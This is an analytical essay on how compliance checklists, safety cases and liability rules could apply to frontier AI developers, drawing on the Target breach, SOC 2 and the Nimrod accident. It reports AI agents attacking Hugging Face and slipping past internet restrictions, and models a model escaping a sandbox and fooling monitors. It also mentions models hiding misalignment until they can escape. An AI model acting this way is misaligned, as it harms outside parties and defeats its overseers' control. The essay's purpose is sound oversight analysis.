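The attackers who breached Target used login details stolen from Fazio Mechanical Services, a refrigeration contractor that had access to Target's network for billing and project management. Fazio reportedly relied on free antivirus software that didn't monitor its computers in real time. The attackers moved from the edge of the network to the cash registers and installed software that copied card data before it was encrypted. They took details of about 40 million cards and personal information on up to 70 million people.

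The Senate Commerce Committee's *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014) is the best public account of how the standard related to these failures. The committee's majority staff relied mainly on press reports and expert analyses, so some details are uncertain. KrebsOnSecurity (2015) later obtained the results of a confidential investigation that Target had commissioned from Verizon days after the breach.

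| Apparent failure | What PCI DSS said at the time |
|---|---|
| Target rarely asked minor contractors for a second login step | Required one for remote access to payment networks, but the contractor's billing system was technically separate |
| Attackers may have used a default account in management software | Required firms to change or remove unneeded default accounts |
| Malicious software ran on the registers | Required firms to monitor critical system files for changes |
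| Nothing stopped an intruder inside the network from reaching every register | Recommended isolating card systems, but did not require it |
| Staff did not act on warnings | Required firms to have people available to respond to alerts |

The standard therefore addressed most of the problems in some way. Target either wasn't meeting several requirements or was meeting them too weakly to stop the attack.

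The unheeded warnings would have been the hardest failure for a checklist to prevent. Target recorded more than a billion events on its systems each day, according to *Written Testimony* (Mulligan, 2014). Software reduced these to a few hundred for the security team, who opened dozens of cases for further assessment. Mulligan said that some of the intruders' activity had reached the team, and that Target was questioning the judgements its staff had made. Press reports described urgent alerts each time the attackers installed software to move the stolen data out. The Senate staff acknowledged that these may have looked like false alarms if the system produced many of them. An assessor can confirm that a company has an alert system and staff to monitor it, but not that the staff will recognize which alerts are real.

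| | Heartland | Target |
|---|---|---|
| **Attackers entered** | December 2007 | 12 November 2013 |
| **Passed assessment** | April 2008 | 20 September 2013 |
| **Learned of the theft** | January 2009 | December 2013 |
| **Cards affected** | About 130 million | About 40 million |
| **Cost to the company** | About $140 million in committed payouts | $292 million, or $202 million after insurance |

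Target (2017) reported the final cost of its data breach as $202 million. That is slightly more than an average day's sales in the first quarter of 2014, but nearly half of the company's profit for that quarter. It doesn't include lost sales, or losses that banks and customers bore themselves.

### Has anyone breached a compliant company?

In March 2009, Ellen Richey, a senior risk executive at Visa, said that nobody had yet found a breached company to be complying with PCI DSS at the time of the breach. Verizon made a similar claim in 2015 about ten years of its own investigations. If "compliant" means that a company passed its last assessment, the claim is false, because Heartland and Target had both passed theirs before they were breached. The claim is almost impossible to disprove if "compliant" means meeting every requirement at the moment of the breach.

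Mulligan testified that Target had met about 300 requirements. Suppose a company meets each of 300 requirements on 99% of days, and that lapses in one don't affect the others. It then meets all of them on only

$$0.99^{300} \approx 0.05$$

or about 5% of days. A thorough investigator who arrived on a random day would find at least one lapse about 95% of the time, whether or not there had been a breach. Someone who investigates after a breach also knows where to look.

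The investigators may also have a client with money at stake. Target told shareholders in its *Form 10-Q* (2014) that an investigator working for the card networks had claimed the company was not compliant at the time of the breach. Target believed it would owe the networks compensation only if a court found that it had not been compliant and that this had contributed to the breach. The investigator's finding may still have been right, since the Senate staff and Verizon described serious weaknesses, and Target had an equally strong interest in disputing it.

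If card companies withdraw compliance after every breach, the number of compliant companies breached will stay at zero no matter how well the standard works. Rich Mogull, a security consultant, told SC Media that Heartland was not the first company to pass an assessment, suffer a breach and then hear from the card companies that it hadn't complied. If Heartland did fall out of compliance within two weeks, as the card companies' explanation implies, an annual certificate gave its customers very little information about the rest of the year.

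A fair test would examine companies that hadn't suffered a breach as closely as those that had. Verizon's payment security reports come closest, because they record how many organizations still meet every requirement when checked between annual assessments. According to the edition published in 2022, the share peaked at 55.4% in 2016, fell to 27.9% in 2019 and recovered to 43.4% in 2020. Verizon sells assessments and security services, so it benefits when companies worry about these numbers, and its clients aren't a random sample. But the figures suggest that many companies reach full compliance for their assessment and then fail to maintain it.

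They also appear to support Visa's claim, but that depends on how much stricter an investigation after a breach is than a routine check. If the two are equally strict, 43.4% of all companies were compliant, and compliance made no difference, the chance of finding no compliant company among ten that had suffered breaches would be only about 0.3%. If an investigator would find a lapse at 95% of companies, that chance is about 60%, even if the standard is useless.

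### SOC 2 and the allegations against Delve

Software companies often commission a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls 2) report because business customers ask for one before handing over their data. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the criteria, which cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. Only the security criteria are compulsory. They set fairly general requirements, such as restricting access to authorized people, and the company describes the controls it uses to meet them. An independent accountant then gives an opinion on those controls.

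A SOC 2 Type 1 report covers whether a company's controls are suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, often three to twelve months. Suppose a company says it removes departing employees' access within one day. For a Type 1 report, the accountant reads the procedure and judges whether it would meet the criterion. For a Type 2 report, the accountant might also pick 25 people who left and check the access records to see whether each one's access was removed on time.

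If the company had written "within 30 days", all 25 cases could pass even though a former employee had weeks to copy customer data. The accountant could object that 30 days is too long to meet the criterion, so SOC 2 review goes slightly beyond checking whether the company kept its promises. But the company proposes the standard, and the accountant must decide whether to challenge it.

Delve is a start-up that sells software to help companies obtain SOC 2 reports and other certificates. *Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), published anonymously in March 2026, accused the start-up of producing fake evidence, writing conclusions for audit firms that then approved them without proper review, and skipping major requirements while telling clients they were fully compliant. *The Delve Scandal*, a blog post by Captain Compliance, a company in the same industry, traces the allegations to a publicly accessible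 spreadsheet with links to hundreds of confidential draft reports. It describes an analysis of 494 SOC 2 reports that allegedly found conclusions written in advance.

Delve has disputed aspects of the claims, according to Mondaq's *The Delve Scandal*. The company has since left Y Combinator, the start-up investor that backed it, but no court or regulator appears to have ruled on the allegations. The accounting commentator Blake Oliver said in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that he hadn't verified them but considered them specific enough to take seriously.

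Shared wording would prove little by itself, because many start-ups use the same cloud services and controls, so honest reports on them should look alike. Test results written before anyone ran a test would be much stronger evidence of fraud. A customer with a single report would struggle to tell whether it was false, because a false report can describe the same controls as a true one. Someone with hundreds of reports can look for identical results, or for an improbable absence of incidents, which Mondaq suggests should make readers curious. SOC 2 reports are usually confidential, so outsiders can rarely make these comparisons without a leak. They would have the same difficulty with the private audit reports that California's new law allows.

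### Evidence that checklists help

These failures don't show that companies would be safer without a checklist. *Card Industry Security Standards Draw Heat From Congress* (CU Times, April 2009) reported that Representative Yvette Clarke, who chaired a House hearing on PCI DSS that year, didn't believe the standards were worthless, only that compliance wasn't enough to keep a company secure. To find out how much a standard helps, a researcher can compare certified companies with uncertified ones, still counting a company as certified after a breach.

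Cyber Essentials, a certificate that the British government launched in 2014, covers five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, prompt software updates, limits on who can access what, and protection against malicious software. For the basic certificate, a company answers a questionnaire and an outside body reviews the answers. Cyber Essentials Plus adds technical tests. The government has cited insurance data in which organizations with the controls made 92% fewer claims.

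Careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, which could explain some or all of that difference. Suppose careful companies make claims at a rate of 1% a year and careless ones at 12.5%. If every careful company got certified and no careless one did, certified companies would make 92% fewer claims even if the certificate changed nothing. The real effect is presumably between zero and 92%, and the insurance figure alone can't narrow that range much.

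Technical tests avoid this problem because they can compare the same network with and without the controls. Researchers at Lancaster University examined 200 known weaknesses exploitable over the internet, using networks modelled on those of real small companies. The five controls blocked or reduced nearly all of the attacks, all of which would have worked without them. This is good evidence that the controls stop common attacks when a company actually uses them. It doesn't show how many certified companies use them, or how well they would work against intruders as persistent as those who breached Target.

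Sometimes the checklist omits the most useful measure. At the 2009 hearing, David Hogan of the National Retail Federation argued that card companies should stop requiring merchants to store card data, instead of expecting millions of shops to protect it. Target's registers also had to read magnetic stripes, which criminals could copy onto counterfeit cards. Chip cards make such copies much harder to use. Mulligan told senators that in Canada, where retailers had adopted chip cards, losses from copied cards fell by 72% between 2008 and 2012, according to industry estimates. Even a merchant that followed every PCI DSS rule could not redesign the cards, though the companies that wrote the rules could.

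### What carries over to AI

AI auditors will face Heartland's problem of deciding which systems to examine. An auditor might check the safeguards on a developer's public chatbot but not on the environments where the developer tests new models. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from a test environment. An audit of safeguards should therefore cover any system from which a model could reach the outside world, including those the developer doesn't consider part of its product.

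An AI developer could also ignore alerts, as Target did. It can promise to monitor its models for misbehaviour, and an auditor can confirm that the monitoring software ran every day. To find out whether anyone would respond to an alert, the auditor could plant a realistic false incident and time the reaction. This fairly simple check would test the staff as well as the software.

States should also avoid the card companies' habit of revising the record after a failure. If Illinois concluded after every serious incident that the developer hadn't really complied, its audits would never appear to fail. Officials could instead keep each audit's original conclusion and count how many incidents occur at developers that passed. A developer may deserve a penalty for a lapse the auditor missed, but it should still count against the audit.

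Security engineers also know many controls that work, which gives PCI DSS and Cyber Essentials an advantage that alignment work lacks. The same controls would help protect a developer's model weights from ordinary thieves, so regulators could use a security checklist almost unchanged for that part of AI safety. They could require a second login step for everyone with access to the weights, and an auditor could test it in an afternoon. But nobody has a comparable list of steps that reliably prevent a model from deceiving people, and a mandatory list of alignment techniques might only preserve those that were popular when officials wrote it.

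Security checklists also improve because failures are common. If 10,000 certified companies each have a 2% chance of making an insurance claim in a year, insurers will see about 200 claims and can learn which controls were missing. AI catastrophes will probably be too rare for officials to learn this way. After the first, they would have only a single case for working out which safeguards mattered.

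## Prescribing techniques, setting outcomes or requiring a risk-management process

Legislators can tell AI developers which controls to install, as PCI DSS mostly does for merchants, or let them choose their own, as SOC 2 does for software companies. They can also set a result and leave the method open. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, sort rules by whether they act on the planning, acting or output stage of a firm's work. Outputs include harms such as pollution as well as goods for sale.

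| Kind of rule | Stage | Example from food safety | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive** | Acting | Heat milk to a set temperature | Put a watermark in every generated image |
| **Outcome-based** | Outputs | Keep *Salmonella* below a set level | Keep the yearly risk of catastrophe below 1 in 10,000 |
| **Management-based** | Planning | Find the points where food could become contaminated, and control them | Write a safety framework and follow it |

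### Which kind suits AI

Coglianese and Lazer expect prescriptive rules to work where firms have similar operations and technology changes slowly, because one good solution then fits everyone. Outcome-based rules need outputs that the government can measure accurately at a reasonable cost. Where neither condition holds, they see a strong case for management-based rules, because firms know much more than the government about their own hazards.

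Frontier developers meet only half of the first condition. They are few and train similar networks on similar chips, but their methods change within months. They fail the second condition because catastrophes are too rare to count and there is no agreed measure of alignment. Management-based rules are therefore the natural choice, and the American framework laws take this approach.

The lack of a measure also makes these rules hard to check. An official needs to read the plan only when the output can't be measured, and without that measurement the official has little to judge the plan against.

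With perhaps a dozen frontier developers to oversee, AI regulators could afford to review every plan before a developer acts on it, if they could hire people able to judge the plans. By contrast, the American rule on preventing chemical accidents at work covered more than 25,000 sites, far too many for officials to approve every plan in advance. Funding can also limit advance review. When Coglianese and Lazer wrote, Canada approved fish processors' food-safety plans before they took effect, while the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which had less money for the task, read them during inspections.

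### Why a firm might prefer not to look

A regulator can require a firm to plan, to carry out its plan, or both. Coglianese and Lazer show why requiring only the second can backfire. Suppose a firm has a 10% chance of discovering, through planning, a change that would save it $1 million. Planning is then worth $100,000 on average, and the firm will do it voluntarily if it costs less than that. Now add a 10% chance that planning will uncover a danger that the regulator would force the firm to spend $2 million fixing. The expected value becomes

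$$0.1 \times \$1\text{ million} - 0.1 \times \$2\text{ million} = -\$100{,}000$$

so the firm would rather not plan at all.

A law that made developers stop training whenever their own tests revealed deception would have the same flaw, since a developer could avoid having to stop by testing less. The regulator would also have to require the tests and judge whether the developer had seriously tried to find deception.

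Requiring only a plan can work if firms profit from carrying it out. Massachusetts requires factories that use large amounts of toxic chemicals to plan how to use less, but not to carry out the plans. In a survey that Coglianese and Lazer cite, about 80% of factories reported carrying out at least some of the projects they had identified, presumably because using fewer chemicals often saves money. Some AI safety work also pays for itself, such as stopping a model from deleting customers' files. But most of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on people outside the firm, so for the gravest risks a regulator would probably have to enforce both planning and action.

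### Rules that name a technique

Bommasani and colleagues mention a Californian law that requires providers of generative AI to include digital watermarks in what their systems produce. Compliance is fairly easy to check, since an inspector can generate an image and look for the mark, but this doesn't show whether the mark would survive an attempt to remove it. Guha and colleagues point out that experts dispute whether text can be watermarked reliably, and California's law leaves text out.

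Prescriptive rules for alignment would quickly become outdated. A legislator in 2023 might have required developers to train chatbots on human ratings of their answers, then the leading method. OpenAI could have followed that rule and still had its agents attack Hugging Face in 2026, because the danger came from agents working with software tools inside a test environment. A rule can also require something that later looks harmful, such as penalizing bad thoughts in a model's written reasoning, which OpenAI now avoids.

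### Rules that set an outcome

An outcome-based rule targets the harm itself, so a developer can't satisfy it by using a useless technique. But nobody can confirm compliance in time. To be 95% confident that developers met a limit of one catastrophe per 10,000 developer-years, a regulator would need about 30,000 developer-years without one. With ten developers, that would take 3,000 years.

Nuclear regulators partly avoid this problem by calculation. Engineers know from long experience how often individual pumps and valves fail, and they combine those rates to estimate the chance of a meltdown. AI developers have no comparable failure rates for the parts of a model.

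Officials can also demand safety without defining it. Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, an essay from June 2026, complained that developers in effect needed the American government's approval to release their most capable models, but that nobody, including the government, knew the requirements. It predicted that the answer would always be "no" until a standard existed. This proved too pessimistic, because informal negotiations soon ended the restrictions on Anthropic's models, but a company can pass that kind of test by negotiating well.

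New Zealand's Building Act 1991 replaced detailed instructions for building houses with a code of required outcomes. Walls had to keep water out, and the structure had to last at least 50 years. Builders could choose their own methods, and a developer could hire a private certifier instead of using the local council. Many builders put up houses with plaster cladding and little or no roof overhang, and from the late 1990s they often used untreated timber. Water got in behind the cladding and rotted the frames, usually out of sight. In 2009 the accounting firm PwC estimated that about 42,000 homes were affected, at a cost of around NZ$11 billion.

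No inspector can tell in the first year whether a frame will last 50 years. Councils and certifiers therefore had to predict durability from plans and site visits, and many had little experience of the new materials. The change in timber standards and weak supervision of certifiers also contributed to the failure, so it isn't clean evidence against outcome-based rules. Peter May, a political scientist who studied the case, put much of the blame on poor accountability. But an AI regulator would find it even harder to predict outcomes, since a surveyor can at least open a wall and look at the timber. Volkswagen cheated on its emissions test even though exhaust fumes are much easier to measure.

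### Rules that require a process

Management-based rules stay useful for longer because a developer can revise its plan when a new danger appears. The best evidence that these rules can also change what firms do comes from a 2007 study by the economist Lori Bennear. Fourteen American states had laws like the one in Massachusetts, and Bennear compared toxic releases from about 31,000 factories in states with and without them. The laws reduced releases by roughly 30%, but the effect was no longer detectable after about six years.

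The factories may have made the cheapest reductions first and then had little reason to go further. Some of the reported decline may also be an artefact of the rules, because factories reported their own releases, and only for chemicals they used above a certain amount. Bennear later estimated that factories dropping below such thresholds could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. If the results carry over to AI, a new planning duty would produce some real improvements at first, and officials should expect less from each later round. New kinds of model might keep planning productive for longer by creating new problems to find.

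Food safety shows how enforcing planning rules can be reduced to checking paperwork. American food companies must identify where contamination could occur, set limits at those points and record whether they keep to them. The FDA inspected fish processors only once a year, and about half the time the production line it had chosen wasn't running, so inspectors could only read documents. The Department of Agriculture had inspectors in every meat plant, but according to Coglianese and Lazer, those inspectors could judge only whether a plant followed its plan, not whether the plan was any good. Two of the department's inspection offices expected to need up to five more years to review all their plants' plans.

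Companies also had a reason to leave out hazards that an inspector was unlikely to notice, especially those that were expensive to fix. This weakens the main argument for management-based rules, because the hazards only the firm understands are also the ones it can most easily hide. An AI developer that discovered a subtle way for its model to evade monitoring would have the same reason to leave it out, and could easily do so.

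More detailed requirements would help inspectors but reduce the flexibility that makes these rules attractive. Developers can also keep what the law requires separate from their other practices. OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to show how its practices fit Californian and European rules, and says that its older Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go beyond the law. An official who checks only the Frontier Governance Framework might learn little about those additional practices.

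### Safety cases and the burden of proof

Requiring a safety case is a demanding kind of management-based rule. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where accidents can kill many people, such as nuclear power, have used them for decades. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

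Suppose a developer wants to continue training a model that might try to escape. Its safety case could make three claims, each with evidence:

1. The model can't get out of its isolated test environment, known as a sandbox. Experts attacked the sandbox and succeeded in only 1 of 100 attempts.
2. If the model gets out, a monitor will notice. In trials it missed 1 escape in 20.
3. If the monitor raises an alarm, staff will stop the model in time. In drills they were too slow 1 time in 10.

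If these failures are independent, an escape attempt succeeds with probability

$$\frac{1}{100} \times \frac{1}{20} \times \frac{1}{10} = \frac{1}{20{,}000}$$

But a model capable enough to break out of the sandbox may also be able to fool the monitor and avoid alarming the staff. If the three safeguards always failed together, the true figure could be as high as 1 in 100, which is 200 times worse. A safety case helps because it states the assumption that the safeguards fail independently, so a reviewer can challenge it. A safety framework could list the same three safeguards without stating that assumption.

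Safety cases also shift the burden of proof. Under California's law, the Attorney General must show that a developer did something wrong, so unclear evidence usually favors the developer. If a developer needs an accepted safety case before it can proceed, unclear evidence counts against it, which is a large change in a field where evidence is so often unclear. Strict reviewers would effectively ban a very capable model if nobody could make a convincing case for it, while lenient reviewers may accept whatever argument developers produce. Either way, somebody still has to judge the argument, and a long document can make that harder.

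### The loss of an RAF Nimrod

On 2 September 2006 a Nimrod surveillance aircraft of Britain's Royal Air Force caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in flight, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had most likely reached a very hot air duct beside one of the tanks, a danger that had been in the design for decades.

BAE Systems, the company responsible for the Nimrod's design, prepared a safety case for the Ministry of Defence between 2001 and 2005, with another company, QinetiQ, as independent adviser. Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, led the official review of the accident and reported in 2009 that the safety case had been the best chance to catch the fault. He found that it was full of errors and that nearly everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for some 30 years, so they treated the safety case as documentation of what they already believed.

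BAE Systems presented the work as finished although it had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified. QinetiQ supported the result without having read BAE's reports. A hot-air duct on another Nimrod had burst in 2004, which should have prompted everyone to reconsider the danger, but it didn't.

Haddon-Cave argued that military safety cases in general were too long, that outside contractors wrote them with little input from the people who flew and maintained the aircraft, and that audits checked only the process. He wanted to keep safety cases but make them shorter and have them written in-house. He also proposed calling them "risk cases" so that people would start by looking for dangers instead of trying to demonstrate safety.

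### OpenAI's proposal

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because AI systems are hard to analyse as rigorously as aircraft or nuclear plants.

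卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, describes the proposed procedure in detail. Several parts of it would guard against what went wrong with the Nimrod.

| Failing in the Nimrod case | OpenAI's guideline | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone assumed the aircraft was safe | Another team member writes a report attacking the safety case, and the training team must answer it | The critic works for the same company |
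| BAE left hazards open but presented the work as finished | A research leader, the head of safety and the chief scientist each have a veto | All three are executives, and delays cost the company money |
| The independent adviser didn't read the reports | Auditors get enough access to verify the argument | OpenAI decides what is enough |
| People treated the work as a routine document | The senior leader of the training run is accountable for it, including in performance reviews | Fast progress may still count for more |
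| Nobody reconsidered the danger after the duct burst | OpenAI prepares to pause all affected runs if a new finding undermines the case | Somebody has to recognize that the finding matters |

The critic's report is probably the most useful of these, since Haddon-Cave's main complaint was that nobody had tried to prove the aircraft dangerous. The reports would help more if OpenAI published them, or at least showed them to a regulator, because a weak critique would then embarrass the company.

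OpenAI has since taken some of these steps. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) reports that the company has introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, from research to internal use to public release. The September guidelines were narrower, covering only reinforcement learning and not deployment, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

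OpenAI also signed agreements on 16 November with four outside assessors whose work will complement its safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that one of them, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months to examine claims such as that training did not encourage the model to work covertly against its developers. This should be much better than QinetiQ's review. OpenAI can redact confidential evidence, but it cannot redact a conclusion merely because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions limit its findings. Mowshowitz points out that the agreements still fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

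Following the procedure fully and honestly might still not be enough. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz calls the guidelines a good list to aspire to but doubts that completing it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. A list covers only the dangers its writers thought of, and people can list a danger and then misjudge it, as happened with the Nimrod's hazard log.

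Company culture also matters. David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before he resigned, called the company's culture "broken" and said it wasn't taking enough care as it moved from launch to launch, according to Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*. He is one former employee, but he knew the reports well, and he is criticizing the work behind them.

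OpenAI's leaders later proposed a similar burden of proof for the whole industry. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards each time a model was about to cross an agreed capability limit. OpenAI would set the limits partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next part of a text. Its chief scientist concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and don't capture gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published values, because these come from its internal code. A developer could therefore avoid having to show adequate safeguards by reporting that its model was below the limit. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

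### Narrow rules that an inspector could check now

Some parts of AI safety do meet Coglianese and Lazer's conditions for simpler rules. Protecting model weights from theft is mostly ordinary computer security, which changes more slowly than alignment research. Other duties produce immediate results that an inspector can test, even though the catastrophes they guard against are rare.

| Rule | How an inspector could check it | What it wouldn't show |
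|---|---|---|
| Limit how much data can leave the computers that store model weights | Try to send out a large dummy file | Whether an insider could copy the weights to a disk |
| Allow no live internet access during frontier training | Try to reach outside services from the training system | Whether a capable model could find a gap that the inspector missed |
| Keep records of what AI agents do in storage that nobody can alter | Try to change an old record | Whether anyone reads the records |
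| Pause a model if staff can't rule out a serious alert within 30 minutes | Compare the times in the logs | Whether staff judged the alerts correctly |

Limits on outgoing data help protect a model's weights from theft because the weights are so large. If they took up 2 terabytes and only 5 gigabytes a day could leave the system, a thief would need 400 days to send them out over the network. Anthropic introduced such limits in 2025.

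The other three rules come from OpenAI's own plans. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI recommends "write-once" storage for agents' records. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI set 30-minute targets for raising alerts and for deciding whether to pause, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

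Regulators should specify the result in such rules when they can test for it. In September 2026 one of OpenAI's agents got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI would have complied with a rule requiring developers to install a filter, but the query would have breached a rule against any outside connection.

How often inspectors need to visit depends on the rule. Coglianese and Lazer note that an occasional visit is enough to confirm that a firm has installed a refrigerator, but that a firm may clean its work surfaces only while somebody is watching. An occasional visit could likewise confirm that OpenAI has installed write-once storage, but not that its staff respond to alerts when no inspector is there. An inspector can't watch them around the clock, but could check a year of alert times in an afternoon if write-once storage had prevented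 anyone from editing them. A legislature that wants to start with a single narrow rule should therefore probably choose the one on records.

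## Liability when a developer's care cannot be observed

Legislators could also let developers choose their own precautions and make them pay for any harm their models cause. No official would need to judge a safety plan in advance, because the threat of damages would give developers a reason to be careful. The liability rule would determine whether a court later had to judge that care.

Under negligence, a developer pays for harm only if a court finds that it took less than reasonable care. Under strict liability, it pays for any harm it causes, however careful it was. Most accident law uses negligence and reserves strict liability for especially dangerous activities, such as blasting with explosives. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants courts to treat frontier AI much as they treat these activities. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he gives the example of a neighbour whose pet tiger bites off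 your hand. The neighbour must compensate you even if they took reasonable precautions.

Shavell (2008), in *Liability for Accidents*, states the difference formally. If a firm spends $x$ on care, an accident that does harm $h$ happens with probability $p(x)$, which falls as $x$ rises. Society wants to minimize

$$x + p(x)h$$

A strictly liable firm bears both costs, so it chooses the level of care that is best for society. The court only has to establish the harm and who caused it, without examining $x$. Under negligence, the court must also find out what $x$ was and know enough about $p(x)$ to work out what it should have been. For AI, this is the same judgement that regulators are unable to make.

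Courts may also exclude anything too hard to assess from the negligence standard, and Shavell gives research and development as an example. A court might therefore ask whether OpenAI tested a model before releasing it, but not whether OpenAI had done enough alignment research in the three years before that.

### A $50 billion example

Suppose that care costs a developer $300 million a year and cuts the yearly chance of a $50 billion harm from 2% to 1%. Care then reduces the expected harm by $500 million a year, which is more than it costs, so the developer should take care.

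Under strict liability, a developer that could pay the full $50 billion in damages would spend the $300 million that care costs, because doing so would cut its expected damages from $1 billion to $500 million. A developer that could pay only $10 billion would not, because care would cut its expected damages by just $100 million, from $200 million to $100 million. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem.

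Under negligence, suppose that courts detect carelessness with probability $q$ and never blame a careful firm. A careful developer then pays $300 million for care and nothing in damages. A careless developer that could pay in full expects to pay $q$ times $1 billion, so it takes care if

$$q \times \$1\text{ billion} > \$300\text{ million}, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.3$$

The $10 billion developer expects to pay at most $200 million for being careless, even if courts catch it every time, so it never takes care.

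| Developer can pay | Strict liability | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| $10 billion | No care | No care |
| $20 billion | No care | Care if $q$ exceeds 0.75 |
| $50 billion | Care | Care if $q$ exceeds 0.3 |

Negligence works better for the developer in the middle row because taking care removes all of its liability, whereas under strict liability care only halves it. But negligence works better only if courts detect at least three in four careless developers.

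Courts also make the opposite mistake of blaming careful developers. If this happens with probability $f$, a developer that can pay in full takes care only if $1{,}000q - 500f > 300$, in millions of dollars. A court that can't tell good safety work from bad, and blames half of all developers whether or not they took care, creates an incentive of only $250 million, below the $300 million needed. Strict liability sets both $q$ and $f$ to 1, which raises the incentive to $500 million. A court that can only guess whether a developer took care would therefore do better to ignore care and make every developer pay for the harm it causes.

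### Choosing between liability and regulation

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) identifies four considerations that should decide between liability and advance regulation: who knows more about the risk, whether firms can pay for the harm, whether they might escape being sued, and what each system costs to run.

When firms know more than regulators, that favours liability, because each firm can choose the precautions that suit it. AI developers know more than officials about their own models, but they don't know $p(x)$ either, and an overconfident developer will respond weakly to the threat of damages. If it believed care would cut the risk from 0.1% to 0.05%, it would expect to save only $25 million in damages and wouldn't spend $300 million on care.

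The case for regulation over liability is stronger when developers cannot pay for all the harm they might cause. The largest developers could probably pay for many of the harms that California counts as catastrophic, since the threshold for property damage is $1 billion. But a pandemic could cost trillions. Even a developer with a very high market value might be unable to pay $50 billion, because the catastrophe would lower its share price.

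The chance that a developer will escape suit also favours regulation, and the main obstacle to suing is proving causation. Hugging Face could identify who had attacked it because OpenAI's systems held records of what the agents did. Suppose instead that terrorists make a pathogen with help from three chatbots and some published papers. The victims' families would have to show that one particular model contributed, and its developer would reply that the terrorists could have found the information elsewhere. Strict liability doesn't remove this difficulty. If victims could trace the $50 billion harm to the developer with probability $a$, care would save the developer $a$ times $500 million, so the developer would take care only if $a$ exceeded 0.6.

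The textbook remedy is to raise damages to offset the chance that a developer escapes liability. If victims succeed in one case out of four, Shavell would have courts award four times the harm. That comes to $200 billion here, which even fewer developers could pay. Since January 2026, California has at least barred defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026). They can still argue that their model didn't cause the harm.

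Liability usually costs less to run than inspection, because courts act only after an accident, whereas inspectors have to visit everyone. But Shavell cites estimates that legal and other costs come to a dollar or more for each dollar a victim receives. Inspecting frontier developers would be cheap relative to the stakes, because there are only about a dozen of them. IFP's proposed testing centre would cost $84 million a year, less than a third of what one developer spends on care in the example.

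These considerations support liability for harms that developers can pay for and that are easy to trace, and regulation for catastrophes. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) puts more weight on liability. Responding to three researchers who saw it mainly as a "gap-filler" until proper regulation arrived, he argues that liability directly addresses the central problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. His argument is strong if developers actually pay damages, so it depends heavily on his proposals for harms that nobody could pay for.

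### Punitive damages for near misses

Weil would make developers pay in advance for catastrophes whose damages they could not afford. When a model does limited harm in a way that suggests it could have done far more, a court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. In his example in Noema, an AI system used by a drug company reveals its misalignment by harming people on a small scale. A system more aware of its situation might have served its users faithfully until it could escape human control.

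In the $50 billion example, the developer has $10 billion and can't pay the other $40 billion. Its expected damages are therefore lower than the expected harm, by $800 million if it is careless and $400 million if it is careful. Suppose that near misses happen in 20% of years at a careless developer and in 10% at a careful one. Punitive damages of $4 billion for each near miss would exactly make up the shortfall in both cases. Taking care would then save the developer $500 million in expected damages, so it would take care. It could also afford the $4 billion.

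But suppose that, for $50 million, the developer could train its model not to misbehave in the ways that cause near misses, without making a catastrophe any less likely. A careless developer that did this would face total costs of $250 million, compared with $800 million for a careful developer that didn't. Punitive damages would then give developers an incentive to conceal the risk instead of reducing it. In a reply to a comment on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil agrees that this is a potential Goodhart problem. He would therefore impose the heaviest punitive damages for near misses that a developer can't easily prevent without also reducing the risk of catastrophe. Courts would have to decide which near misses those are, and alignment researchers would probably disagree about it.

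Weil also concedes, in a post for the Institute for Law & AI, that liability has trouble with enormous harms that are likely to come without warning. If a model successfully hid its aims, there would be no near miss to sue over. He adds that courts couldn't sensibly hold a developer responsible for starting a race in which its rivals hurried and took less care.

American law would need to change a good deal to accommodate Weil's approach. Weil says it currently requires provable negligence and greatly limits punitive damages. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few awards of ten or more times the compensatory damages would be constitutional. If a near miss did $10 million of damage, Weil's approach could call for 400 times that amount. The court has let judges consider likely harm as well as actual harm, which would help Weil's case, but a judge would still need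 some estimate of a catastrophe that has never happened.

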